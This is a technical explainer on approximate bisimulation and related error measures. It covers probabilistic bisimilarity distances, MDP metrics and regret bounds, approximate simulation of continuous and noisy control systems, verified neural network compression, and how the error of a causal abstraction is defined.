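If the undiscounted bisimilarity distance between two systems is d, the probability of any linear-time property differs between them by at most d. A linear-time property is one that depends only on the sequence of labels in a run. Examples are whether a label ever appears, always holds or recurs infinitely often. Two optimally coupled runs show the same infinite sequence with probability 1 − d, and when they do, the property holds in both or in neither.

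This guarantee needs neither a time horizon nor a special label for hopeless states. For the noisy stages it gives 0.0975, the correct probability that some bit is wrong. But Bian and Abate note that the bound is not tight in general. In the example where one system makes its random choice a step earlier, the undiscounted distance is ½ even though the distributions over label sequences are identical. A distance of 1, as between the endless copiers, places no limit on how much the probabilities can differ.

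With discounting, a small distance no longer guarantees a small difference in the probability of long-run events. Lowering the endless copier's flip rate brings its discounted distance from the flawless copier as close to 0 as we like, but at any rate above 0 it is still certain to flip eventually, while the flawless copier never does.

A discounted distance d does bound differences in behaviour up to a fixed deadline. Under the best coupling, a difference that first appears after j steps adds its probability times λʲ to d, so the total probability of differences within k steps is at most d/λᵏ. The copier with flip rate 0.001 has d = 0.0089 when λ = 0.9. At ten steps the bound is 0.026, and the true difference is 0.010. At fifty steps the bound is 1.7, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1, while the ε-bisimulation bound equals the true difference, 0.049.

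### Rewards that also shrink with time

The discount does not cause this problem when the quantity of interest also discounts late events. A Markov decision process adds actions and rewards to a Markov chain. In each state an agent picks an action, which determines the reward and the distribution over next states. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, that the agent can achieve from state s, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

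Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, adapted the bisimilarity distance to this setting by replacing the comparison of labels with a comparison of rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, and with the weights that they call natural, their distance satisfies

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [(1 − γ) · |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · K_d(P(s, a), P(t, a))]

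where P(s, a) is the distribution over the next state. The optimal values then satisfy

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)/(1 − γ)

*A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states the same result without the factor 1 − γ, by giving rewards full weight in the distance. The proof starts with all values at 0 and repeatedly updates each state's value to the maximum, over actions, of the reward plus γ times the expected next value. If the bound holds after some round, the current values of any two states differ by at most the scaled distance, so the value function is among those allowed in the maximum form of the Kantorovich distance. The expected next values therefore differ by at most K_d/(1 − γ). Adding the difference in reward gives the same bound for the next round, and because the values converge to V*, the bound holds for V* too.

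Suppose a copier earns a reward of 1 at each step until its first flip and nothing afterwards, with γ = 0.9. The flawless copier then has a value of 10, and a copier with flip rate 0.05 has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9. The distance between them is still 0.31, and dividing it by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives 3.1, exactly the difference in value. The noisy copier is still certain to flip eventually, but a later flip has less effect on both the total reward and the distance, and the two effects shrink at the same rate.

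That reasoning works only if the discount factor in the distance is at least as large as the one applied to the rewards. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) bounds the error from merging states when the two factors differ. If the distance has the smaller factor, the bound includes a term that remains even when every merged group has radius 0. With a factor of 0.9 in the distance and 0.99 for the rewards, this term is 180, which exceeds the largest possible difference in value, 100, when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

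Some tasks have no natural discount, such as reaching a goal with the highest total reward. At γ = 1 the equation can have many solutions, as it can for chains. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by defining the distance as the value of a game. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action there. A matcher answers with an action in the other state and a coupling of the next states, and the difference in reward counts against the matcher. Play then continues from the next pair.

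This value is unique but may be infinite, for example when one state earns 1 forever and the other earns 0. When the optimal total rewards are finite, the distance bounds their difference. For long-run average reward, it bounds the difference in the lasting advantage of starting in one state instead of another, if the best achievable average is the same from every state. Zurek and colleagues also bound the loss from planning on merged states in both settings.

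### Acting on the smaller model

A planner needs more than a bound on values, because the usual aim is to solve the small model and then use its policy (its rule for choosing actions) in the original system. The policy's regret is the reward it loses there compared with the original system's best policy.

If every policy's value in the small model is within B of its value in the original, then using the small model's best policy in the original gives a regret of at most 2B. Moving the original's best policy to the small model loses at most B, the small model's best policy does at least as well there, and moving that policy back loses at most another B. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) uses this argument for an agent that sees only observations. Its regret bound over T steps is 2·L·T·ε, where ε is the tolerance in the observations and L measures how strongly rewards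 can vary with them. The paper calls this bound vacuous for the Tiger problem, a standard test case in which an agent must choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The large penalty depends on the tiger's location, which the observation sequences do not reveal.

For decision processes, *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines approximate bisimulation with separate tolerances for rewards and transitions. For any action, merged states may differ by up to ε_R in reward and by up to ε_P in their probabilities of moving to each group, added over all groups. As with ε-bisimulation, these tolerances apply at every step. The matching argument shows that the optimal values of merged states differ by at most

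(ε_R + γ · ε_P / (2(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

for rewards between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, equal rewards and ε_P = 0.001, this is about 5 on a scale that runs to 100.

*On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* (2025) gives what it describes as the first regret bounds for policies derived from approximate bisimulation abstractions. It compares two ways of turning the small model's policy into one for the original system, naive and smart refinement, and proves strictly better guarantees for smart refinement. Smart refinement also performed significantly better in experiments on Garnet processes, which are randomly generated test cases. The paper attributes part of the difference to the action gap, the margin in value between the best action and the next best. When this gap is wide, small errors in the values don't change which action is chosen. Regret therefore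 depends on how the policy is refined as well as on how close the two models are.

Decision processes have their own version of the problem of unequal step sizes. In *Realizable Abstractions* (2025), a low-level policy that runs for several steps within a block of states carries out each abstract action. If the abstraction meets two tolerances, α and β, the low-level system's value falls short of the abstract one by at most

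α/(1 − γ)² + β·n/((1 − γ)²(1 − γ′))

where n is the number of abstract states and γ′ is the abstract model's discount. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies α by 10,000. If values run from 0 to 100, α must be below 0.01 for the bound to rule anything out.

Even a small loss per decision adds up if the agent can only ever observe the abstract state. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) constructs a process with four states and two actions, in which the abstraction merges two states that require different actions. The merged states have identical rewards, but their transitions differ by η. An agent that sees only the merged state chooses correctly half the time, and each mistake lowers its probability of entering a rewarding state that it would never leave by η/2. Its total regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The regret of a standard learning algorithm that sees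 all four states grows only roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

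## How does approximate simulation work for systems with real-valued states?

Labels either match or differ, which works for binary values but not for real values such as temperature. If one model of a room predicts 20.00 degrees and another predicts 20.01, the bisimilarity distance treats them as completely different. Sorting temperatures into bands doesn't solve this, because two close temperatures can still fall on opposite sides of a boundary. In *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, Girard and Pappas (2007) instead gave each state an output in a metric space, so that the distance between any two outputs can be measured. Exact bisimulation requires the outputs of two systems to start and remain identical, whereas their version only requires them to "start and remain close".

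### Outputs that stay within a tolerance

The systems that Girard and Pappas compare may have infinitely many states. Each move between states has a label, such as the input applied or the time elapsed. System 2 approximately simulates system 1 with precision ε if there is a relation between their states that meets these conditions:

- The outputs of related states are at most ε apart.
- If x and y are related and system 1 can move from x to x′, then system 2 can make a move with the same label from y to some y′ that is related to x′.
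- Every initial state of system 1 is related to some initial state of system 2.

If the relation also meets these conditions with the two systems swapped, the systems are approximately bisimilar with precision ε. Setting ε to 0 gives the exact definitions.

Here ε has the units of the output, such as degrees or metres. In the ε-bisimulation of finite chains, ε was a probability, and a small chance of a mismatch at each step could add up to near certainty over many steps. A tolerance on outputs does not accumulate this way, because the relation must hold again after every move, which keeps the gap between outputs at most ε at every step.

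### When is one direction enough?

To prove that a vehicle never enters a forbidden region, an engineer can use a small model that simulates the vehicle with precision ε. If every position the model can reach is more than ε from the region, the vehicle can't enter it. The model may also have runs that the vehicle could never follow, but these can only cause false alarms.

Designing a controller on the small model requires simulation in the opposite direction. The vehicle must be able to follow every move the controller plans, but the model need not reproduce everything the vehicle can do. An approximate bisimulation works for both uses.

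Approximate simulation in either direction and approximate bisimulation have the same smallest tolerance when each system has a single initial state and, in every state, exactly one move for each label. Each system then has a single run for any sequence of labels. Girard and Pappas prove that the smallest tolerance for deterministic systems depends only on how far apart the outputs of matching runs can get, and here that gap is the same in both directions.

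### Simulation functions

Checking a relation directly would mean examining infinitely many pairs of states. Girard and Pappas avoid this with a simulation function, which assigns a number V(x, y) to each pair of states and has two properties:

- V(x, y) is at least the distance between the outputs of x and y.
- For every move from x to x′, system 2 has a move with the same label from y to some y′ such that V(x′, y′) ≤ V(x, y).

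The output gap never exceeds V(x₀, y₀), the starting value of V. Whatever moves system 1 makes, system 2 can match each one with a move that does not increase V. V therefore never rises above its starting value, and the output gap is never larger than V.

To get a precision for the whole system, we pair each initial state of system 1 with the initial state of system 2 that makes V smallest. The largest value of V among these pairs is a valid ε.

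The smallest simulation function is called the branching distance, and it satisfies

B(x, y) = max( output distance, max over x → x′ of min over y → y′ of B(x′, y′) )

Like the bisimilarity distance, the smallest simulation function V is the least solution of a recursive equation, but it uses the largest gap over the whole future instead of an average over next states. It is hard to compute for continuous systems, but a larger V also gives a correct bound. Control theorists already have methods for finding Lyapunov functions, which never increase as a system runs and are used to prove stability. Similar methods produce simulation functions, as Girard and Pappas showed for systems with bounded disturbances in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*.

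### A room that forgets and a system that doesn't

Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and its normal value, and suppose that a fifth of this difference leaks away at each step:

x′ = 0.8x + u

The heating input u lies between −1 and 1, and x starts between −5 and 5, so x stays in that range. The small model applies the same rule and then rounds the result to the nearest 0.1, so it has 101 states.

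Rounding adds an error of at most 0.05 per step, while the existing gap shrinks to 0.8 of its size. A simulation function for this pair is

V(x, y) = max(|x − y|, 0.25)

By definition, V is at least the output gap. After both models move with the same input, the new gap is at most 0.8V + 0.05. Because V is at least 0.25, 0.05 is at most 0.2V, so the new gap is at most V. If the small model starts at the multiple of 0.1 nearest to x, then V starts at 0.25, and the two temperatures never differ by more than 0.25.

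This bound is almost exact. If both systems start at 0 and the input is always 0.0499, the small model rounds back to 0 at every step while the room slowly warms to 0.2495.

Now replace 0.8 with a larger factor. The table gives the least upper bound on the gap when both systems start at 0.

| Factor | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
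| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 0.80 | 58 | 6,890 |

If the factor is 1 or more, no finite tolerance holds forever, though a finer grid makes a given tolerance hold for longer. A simulation function's starting value must be at least as large as every future gap, so it would have to be infinite.

For this reason, methods that build finite models automatically often assume some form of stability, such as incremental input-to-state stability, under which two runs with the same inputs converge and runs with slightly different inputs stay close. *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016) notes that an algorithm can then construct a finite model for a chosen ε.

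*A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) uses contraction in another way. Its finite model keeps only the most recent inputs and drops the effect of the initial state after a fixed number of steps. In a stable linear system, the effect of an input shrinks geometrically over time, so the total effect of everything the model drops has a bound that holds at all times. In the room, inputs more than 14 steps old contribute at most 5 × 0.8¹⁴, or about 0.22.

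An unstable system can still have a good approximation if the smaller model keeps the unstable part exactly. Girard and Pappas tried this on a 100-dimensional linear system with six unstable dimensions, to check whether the system could reach an unsafe region. A model with only the six unstable dimensions had too large an error bound to prove safety, although the full system was safe. A ten-dimensional model, which also included the slowest-decaying stable directions, was accurate enough to prove it. Computing its reachable outputs and error bound took about 4 seconds, compared with 51 seconds to compute the reachable outputs of the full system.

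Feedback is another remedy if the larger system's inputs can differ from the model's. Suppose a controller makes the system with factor 1.1 follow its rounded model by changing the system's input from u to u + 1.1(y − x). The old gap then cancels at every step, leaving only the new rounding error of at most 0.05. This makes the system follow the model but not the reverse, which is enough for control.

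### Two tolerances for noisy systems

Normally distributed noise is occasionally very large, so no finite output tolerance can hold with certainty. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2016) therefore uses one tolerance, ε, for outputs and another, δ, for probability.

Related states must have outputs within ε of each other. For every input to the small model, a rule called the interface gives an input for the real system. Some coupling of the two next-state distributions must then make the next states related with probability at least 1 − δ. The initial distributions must also have such a coupling.

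The theorem concerns events that depend on the outputs at times 0 to N. For every controller of the small model, there is a controller of the real system such that

P_small(A shrunk by ε) − γ ≤ P_real(A) ≤ P_small(A widened by ε) + γ

where γ = 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ⁺¹. Widening A by ε adds every run that stays within ε of some run in A, while shrinking it keeps only the runs whose neighbours within ε all belong to A. So ε changes the event itself, and δ accumulates in the same way as the per-step tolerance for finite chains.

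The user can accept a larger ε to get a smaller δ, or the reverse. Suppose the room has normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.02 at each step, and the small model has the same dynamics without noise. For a chosen cut-off c, we relate states that are at most 5c apart. If the noise stays below c in magnitude, the next gap is at most 0.8 × 5c + c = 5c, so the states remain related. Then ε is 5c, and δ is at most the probability that the noise exceeds c in magnitude. In general, Haesaert and colleagues give ε = Hc/(1 − L), where L is the factor by which the dynamics contract and H is the Lipschitz constant of the output map.

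| Cut-off c | ε | δ per step | γ over 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0124 | 0.71 |
| 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.0027 | 0.24 |
| 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.000063 | 0.0063 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00000057 | 0.000057 |

Doubling ε turns an almost useless guarantee into a very strong one. But the bound in the first row is far too pessimistic because it assumes that the two states are always at the edge of the relation, while the standard deviation of the actual gap never exceeds 0.034.

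A bound on the typical gap avoids the accumulation. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026) bounds a moment of the output distance, such as its root mean square, uniformly over time. For the noisy room, such a bound implies, by Chebyshev's inequality, that the probability of a gap above 0.25 is below 0.02 at any given time, however late. But summing the probability bounds at 100 points in time gives more than 1, which puts no useful limit on the probability of a large gap somewhere in the run.

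Haesaert and colleagues tested their method on heating in office buildings. In the first case, the real system had two heated zones, random disturbances and a varying outdoor temperature. The small model left out the disturbances and the outdoor temperature. With ε = 0.16 and δ = 0.073, γ is 0.53 after ten outputs and almost 1 after 200. But the gap is expected to exceed 0.16 at most about 15 times in 200 steps, and in the simulated run it did so four times. Each time, the controller reset the small model to match the building and continued.

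The second case was a five-dimensional model of an office, reduced to two dimensions. The controller had to keep the indoor temperature within 0.5 degrees of its normal value for six steps (30 minutes). The output tolerance was about 0.2 degrees, so the reduced model had to stay within about 0.3 degrees. Its probability of doing so was at least 0.743, after an allowance for numerical error. Subtracting γ = 0.0585 gave a guaranteed probability of at least 0.684 for the office. In 100,000 simulated runs, the office stayed within the limit 99.9% of the time, so the guarantee was correct but very cautious, even over six steps.

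### Approximate bisimulation of neural networks

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, apply the idea to verified compression, where a small network replaces a large one and comes with a bound on the difference. They relate the outputs of the two networks on the same input:

ε = max over inputs x in a chosen set of ‖Φ_large(x) − Φ_small(x)‖

The networks must have the same numbers of inputs and outputs, but their depth and width may differ. The relation does not involve hidden layers or require one network to match a sequence of moves by the other, so ε limits the difference in output on ordinary runs but not after someone overwrites a hidden activation. Prabhakar's approximate bisimulation, by contrast, compares the networks layer by layer.

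To compute ε, Xiang and Shao merge the two networks into one. The merged network feeds the same input to both originals, passes the smaller network's activations unchanged through extra layers until the depths match, and subtracts one output from the other in a final layer. A reachability tool then computes a set that contains every possible output of the merged network. The largest norm in this set is an upper bound on the true difference, and Xiang and Shao use it as ε.

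Xiang and Shao first reduced a randomly generated network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons to one with two hidden layers of 10. The tolerance was 26.12, and all the outputs they plotted were within it. Their main test used ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that give collision-avoidance advice to aircraft. Each has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They compressed 27 of these networks to two layers of 10 and checked one safety property, enlarging the unsafe region by ε to allow for the compression error.

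The tolerance ε ranged from 0.0013 to 0.1838. For 18 networks, checking the compressed version proved that the original was safe. The other nine results were inconclusive, and checking the originals showed that three were unsafe and six were safe. ε was at most 0.0254 for the 18 networks proved safe and at least 0.0369 for the six safe networks that the method could not confirm.

Checking all 27 originals took about 2,238 seconds, whereas checking the compressed versions took 13. But the nine inconclusive cases included the slowest networks, and rechecking their originals took 1,792 seconds, so the total time fell by about a fifth. Computing ε also requires analysing a merged network that contains the whole original, so the method is most useful when one ε can be used to check many properties.

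Newer work tries to tighten the bound. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, note that subtracting two complete networks makes the computed range of differences much too wide. The earlier tools ReluDiff and NeuroDiff instead track the difference between corresponding neurons layer by layer, so activity common to both networks cancels. These tools need networks with the same structure, so they can't handle pruning, which removes neurons. SimCert replaces each removed neuron with a dummy neuron that always outputs zero.

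In SimCert, Li and colleagues add a second tolerance, γ, and require the difference to be within ε on at least a share γ of inputs. Standard certification fails if even one input gives a difference above ε, so it cannot distinguish a compressed network that exceeds ε on 0.5% of inputs from one that exceeds it on 10%. Unlike the γ for noisy systems, this share does not grow with time.

Li and colleagues estimate the share with Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for how little the difference varies. In their one-dimensional example, it guarantees a share of 0.236, compared with 0.139 from the usual Hoeffding inequality. A direct calculation from the same linear bounds on the difference gives 0.78, so the new estimate is still loose. They report that, on ACAS Xu and the image-recognition benchmarks MNIST and CIFAR-10, SimCert certified larger regions around a reference input than earlier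 methods did.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) tracks neuron-by-neuron differences between two runs of the same network on different inputs to verify global robustness, which limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. The computed ranges may be too wide, so an apparent violation may be a false alarm. Running the network on the inputs in question can check this.

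A neural network can also provide the relation between two other systems, serving as a learned abstraction map. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025), an encoder network compresses each state of an unknown system into fewer numbers, and a finite model divides the compressed space into regions. Each state is related to the region that contains its encoding. At every step, if the finite model is in its goal region, the real system must be in its goal set with probability at least 1 − δ. If the real system is in an unsafe state, the finite model must indicate this, also with probability at least 1 − δ.

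## How is the error of an approximate causal abstraction defined?

A simulation relation compares two systems as they run without intervention. A causal abstraction must also hold after an intervention sets a variable in the low-level model, so its error depends on the choice of interventions and how they are carried out. Every definition of this error starts from the case where the two models agree exactly.

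### The exact case

Write u for a context, meaning the values of all the background variables that the model does not explain, and i for a low-level intervention. The exact notion that Beckers and colleagues use is τ-abstraction, which requires

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every context u and every allowed intervention i. M_L(u, i) is the resulting low-level state, τ_U translates contexts and ω translates interventions. The equation describes a square. The low-level model runs along the bottom and the high-level model along the top, while the translations lead up the sides, with τ_U and ω on the left and τ on the right. The square commutes if both routes from the bottom left to the top right end in the same high-level state.

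τ determines the translation ω. Applying τ to every low-level state compatible with an intervention i gives a set of high-level states. If these are exactly the high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, ω(i) sets those variables to those values. Otherwise ω(i) does not exist. For example, suppose the low-level variables are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, and the high-level variable is their total. Setting both fixes the total. Setting LDL alone only narrows the total to a range, which no high-level intervention does, so the models don't have to agree on its effects.

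Beckers and Halpern introduced τ-abstraction in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) as a stricter alternative to exact transformation, an earlier notion that does not derive ω from τ. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example where a high-level model is still an exact transformation after one of its causal links is removed. Beckers and Halpern also define strong τ-abstraction, in which the allowed interventions include every possible intervention on the high-level model.

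In a constructive abstraction, the low-level variables fall into separate clusters, one for each high-level variable, plus a possibly empty cluster of leftovers. Each high-level variable depends only on its own cluster. For example, the El Niño model's temperature variable depends only on the grid of sea temperatures. Beckers and colleagues require a constructive abstraction to allow every intervention that ω can translate. This includes setting the leftovers, which ω translates as doing nothing, so the square commutes only if the leftovers have no effect on the high-level state. Geiger and colleagues define ω only for interventions on complete clusters other than the leftovers, so their version places no condition on the effects of intervening on leftover variables.

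### Worst cases, averages and thresholds

To measure how far the square is from commuting, Beckers and colleagues take a metric d on high-level states and define the error as

min over τ_U of max over u and i of d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)))

If the error is at most α, the high-level model is a τ-α approximate abstraction, and α = 0 recovers exact abstraction. The definition minimises over τ_U on the view that the translation of contexts plays no major role, so the most favourable one is enough.

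In the two noisy stages, the context determines which stages flip. An experimenter can set any of the bits, and the metric counts wrong bits. If only stage 1 flips, x and y are both wrong, so the error is 2. It would still be 2 if flips happened once in a billion runs, because the worst case doesn't depend on how likely a context is.

When contexts have probabilities, Beckers and colleagues replace the maximum over contexts with an average but keep the worst intervention. The error is then 0.145, since x is wrong with probability 0.05 and y with probability 0.095. For modellers who worry only about serious errors, another version gives the probability, under the worst intervention, that the error is at least some threshold β. That probability is 0.0975 for β = 1 and 0.0475 for β = 2.

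Taking the minimum over context translations can hide errors. Suppose a and b are background variables, which nobody can set and the metric does not compare, and all four inputs are equally likely. Whenever stage 1 flips, τ_U can translate the input into one with the opposite value of a, for which the flawless model produces the same x as the noisy one. Stage 1's errors then disappear from the calculation, and the average error falls from 0.145 to 0.05. A modeller can prevent this by making the inputs ordinary variables that an experimenter can set.

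A high-level intervention can also have many low-level implementations. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A worst case over low-level interventions includes this implementation, although a heater with a fan would almost never produce it. Their last version therefore gives each high-level intervention a probability distribution over its implementations. It averages the error over contexts and implementations, then takes the worst case over high-level interventions.

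For example, suppose stage 1 stores x on three wires without error, the abstraction map takes the majority, and stage 2 copies only the first wire to y. The allowed interventions set all three wires, so an experimenter can set x to 1 by putting 0, 1 and 1 on them. The high-level model then predicts that y is 1, but y is 0. With the same models and abstraction map, the error is 1 in the worst case, 0 if the experimenter always puts the same bit on all three wires, and 0.25 if every pattern with the right majority is equally likely.

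Older distances between causal models compare their graphs or count differences. The structural Hamming distance counts the pairs of variables whose arrows differ, so it is 0 between the noisy stages and their flawless model. The structural intervention distance counts the pairs of variables for which setting one gives the other a different distribution in the two models. If a and b are fair coins, the only such pair is x and y, so the distance is 1 whether the stages flip 5% or 50% of the time. The count doesn't reflect stage 1's flips, because setting a alone leaves x evenly split in both models. Beckers and colleagues want a distance that reflects the size of the differences, and they allow interventions on several variables at once because some differences appear only then.

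### An error between distributions

Rischel and Weichwald give each high-level variable two maps. A measurement function computes the variable's value from its low-level cluster. An intervention kernel maps each high-level value to a distribution over settings of the cluster, so defining the model includes specifying how people implement its interventions. In the cholesterol example, the kernel could describe the diets that doctors actually prescribe.

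Each choice of a set S of high-level variables and values for them gives two distributions over all the high-level variables. The first comes from setting S to those values in the high-level model. The second comes from drawing low-level settings from the intervention kernel, running the low-level model and applying the measurement functions. The error is the largest Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions, over all choices of S and its values.

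This is easy to calculate when the high-level model predicts one outcome with certainty and the low-level model gives a different outcome with probability e. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then

h(e/2) − h(e)/2

where h(p) is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For one noisy stage, e is 0.05. The divergence is 0.1687 − 0.2864/2 = 0.0255, and its square root, the distance, is 0.160. For both stages together, e is 0.0975, the probability of at least one flip. The divergence is 0.2811 − 0.4610/2 = 0.0506 and the distance is 0.225. An experimenter who sets a and b sees this full difference, while one who sets x sees only stage 2's errors, at distance 0.160. The error of the whole abstraction is therefore 0.225.

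When the failure probability e is small, the distance is close to √(e/2), which is much larger than e. A system that fails once in a million runs has an error of about 0.0007, and halving that error requires cutting the failure rate to a quarter.

Rischel and Weichwald also describe a game, based on the coin flip in the definition of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, that could in principle measure a model's error against reality. The coin decides whether a player sees the outcome of a real intervention or a sample from the model. The player states a probability that it was real and receives a logarithmic score. If the player guesses as well as possible, the average score equals the divergence between the model and reality for that intervention.

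### Should the modeller choose a metric?

Rischel and Weichwald see two problems with a metric on high-level states. First, the modeller has to decide how important the high-level variables are when those variables are new and may turn out to be useless. Second, choosing the metric well requires detailed knowledge of what the model is for, and a modeller with that knowledge could instead check directly whether the model leads to good actions. Rischel and Weichwald prefer an error that measures general resemblance when nobody knows yet how people will use the model.

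Beckers and colleagues leave the metric open because the right choice depends on the researcher's purpose, though they acknowledge that this choice makes a crucial difference to how good an abstraction appears. In their example, a model's variables include gender and height, and the metric gives each variable a weight. A researcher who does not mind wrong predictions about gender can give it a weight of zero, and another can do the same with height.

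The Jensen-Shannon distance doesn't require a metric on outcomes, but researchers must still decide which differences matter, and they do so by choosing the measurement functions. Suppose a deterministic high-level model always predicts a temperature 0.1 degrees too high. If the measurement function records tenths of a degree, the distance is 1, the same as for a model that is off by 30 degrees. If it records whole degrees, most of the errors disappear. Similarly, a researcher who wants to ignore gender must leave it out of the high-level model.

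Rischel and Weichwald's objection is strongest when a researcher or learning algorithm is comparing many candidate sets of high-level variables, because each set would need its own metric. If the variables are already chosen and have natural units, a metric gives a more useful number. Rischel and Weichwald treat the Jensen-Shannon distance as one option, and the Kantorovich distance could replace it in their framework if no map between the spaces increases distances.

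### Four pairs of routes round the square

People who use an abstraction may set variables at one level and read the results at the other. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) defines a separate measure for each combination of levels. The horizontal sides of the square run only from causes to effects, but the vertical sides can be followed in either direction. The abstraction map leads up, and its pseudo-inverse leads down by spreading each high-level value's probability evenly over the low-level values that map to it.

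| Measure | Level where variables are set | Level where results are read | Routes compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency (IC) | Low | High | Across then up; up then across |
| Interventional information loss (IIL) | Low | Low | Across; up, across and down |
| Interventional superresolution information loss (ISIL) | High | High | Across; down, across and up |
| Interventional superresolution consistency (ISC) | High | Low | Across then down; down then across |

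All four measures use the Jensen-Shannon distance and take its largest value over a chosen set of interventions. IIL is always at least as large as IC and ISC, which are both at least as large as ISIL. IIL is the most demanding because it also counts detail lost in the high-level model, whereas a high-level model with a single variable has an IC error of 0.

Rischel and Weichwald's error follows the same routes as ISIL, but uses an intervention kernel instead of ISIL's even spread over low-level settings. Zennaro and colleagues admit that the even spread may be physically meaningless. In the three-wire example, ISIL treats all four wire patterns for each value of x as equally likely and gives 0.371. Rischel and Weichwald's error is 0 if the kernel always puts the same bit on all three wires. IC evaluates each low-level setting separately, including the pattern 0, 1, 1, and gives 1.

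Zennaro and colleagues compared the two measures on a simulated model of smoking and health by learning one abstraction that minimised IC and another that minimised IIL. The IC abstraction was better at making both levels give the same health index. With smoking absent, its two levels gave probabilities of 0.607 and 0.600 for one value of the index, compared with 0.413 and 0.498 for the IIL abstraction. The IIL abstraction was better for predicting car accidents by feeding the abstract model's result back into the detailed model. With smoking present, the true probability of an accident was 0.766, and the IIL abstraction gave 0.680 while the IC abstraction gave 0.341. With smoking absent, even the IIL abstraction gave 0.427 when the true probability was 0.679, so the best available abstraction for a task may still be inaccurate.

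The assessment set is the list of comparisons to make, each consisting of a group of variables to set and another group to read. Zennaro and colleagues describe four kinds:

- The complete set contains every pair of non-empty, non-overlapping groups, including pairs that run from effect to cause.
- The causal set keeps only pairs where the variables being set influence all those being read.
- The parental set keeps only pairs where someone sets exactly the direct causes of the variables being read.
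- A custom set contains whatever pairs the user cares about.

In the running example, the error is 0.225 for the complete and causal sets, but 0.160 for the parental set because it tests each stage separately. Whether a smaller set is better depends on the task. In a simulation of lung cancer under changes to the environment, an abstraction that minimised ISIL over the parental set gave probabilities that differed from the high-level model's by 0.12 to 0.18. With the causal set, the differences were 0.22 to 0.28, because the chosen abstraction compromised among many interventions that did not matter for this task.

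Larger sets also take longer to evaluate. Each comparison needs two matrix multiplications and one distance, and Zennaro and colleagues estimate that the complete set has about 2²ⁿ comparisons for n high-level variables. For ten variables, the exact number of non-overlapping pairs is 57,002, while the parental set has about ten. Checking first whether the abstraction reverses any causal influence can make all these comparisons unnecessary, because a reversal may make the overall error infinite. This check takes time proportional to the number of arrows in the causal graph.

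### Average errors and neural networks

The worst-case error is hard to find in a model with millions of variables, but the average can be estimated by sampling interventions. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) notes that some recent work averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence over interventions for this reason. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) aggregates over environments as well. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) leaves the choice of distance or divergence open, but the error measure is essential because its definition of an abstraction accepts any surjective map and does not require the two models to agree at all.

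Geiger and colleagues offer a general template, the approximate transformation. The user chooses a function Sim that compares two high-level states, a probability distribution P over interventions, and a statistic S, such as the mean or the maximum. The score is

S over i drawn from P of Sim(τ(M_L(i)), M_H(ω(i)))

The definition does not include contexts because the models are deterministic and an intervention supplies their inputs. If S is the maximum and Sim is a metric, the score is a worst-case error like that of Beckers and colleagues.

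In one of their examples, the low-level model adds two whole numbers, while the high-level model rounds both down to multiples of ten before adding them. For 17 and 25, the low-level sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the high-level model adds 10 and 20 to get 30. The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, and 0 otherwise. If all last digits are equally likely, this happens 45% of the time, so the average error is 4.5. The worst-case error is 10.

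Sim can measure either similarity or distance, so a high score may mean a close match or a poor one. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) uses a distance and bounds it by η, which is 0 for an exact transformation. It proves that, under regularity conditions, the η of a learned abstraction shrinks linearly with the training objective.

For neural networks, the usual score is interchange intervention accuracy. An interchange intervention runs the network on a source input, copies the activations of chosen neurons and pastes them into a run on a base input. The high-level model undergoes the corresponding swap. The accuracy is the share of swaps, drawn from P, after which the two models give the same output:

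IIA = E over i drawn from P of [1 if the outputs match, 0 otherwise]

Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task on two pairs of shapes. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The high-level algorithm computes whether the first pair matches, whether the second does, and whether these two results are equal. Suppose the base input is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, so the answer is "false". The source input's second pair is two triangles. Pasting in the source's activations for the second pair should change the answer to "true".

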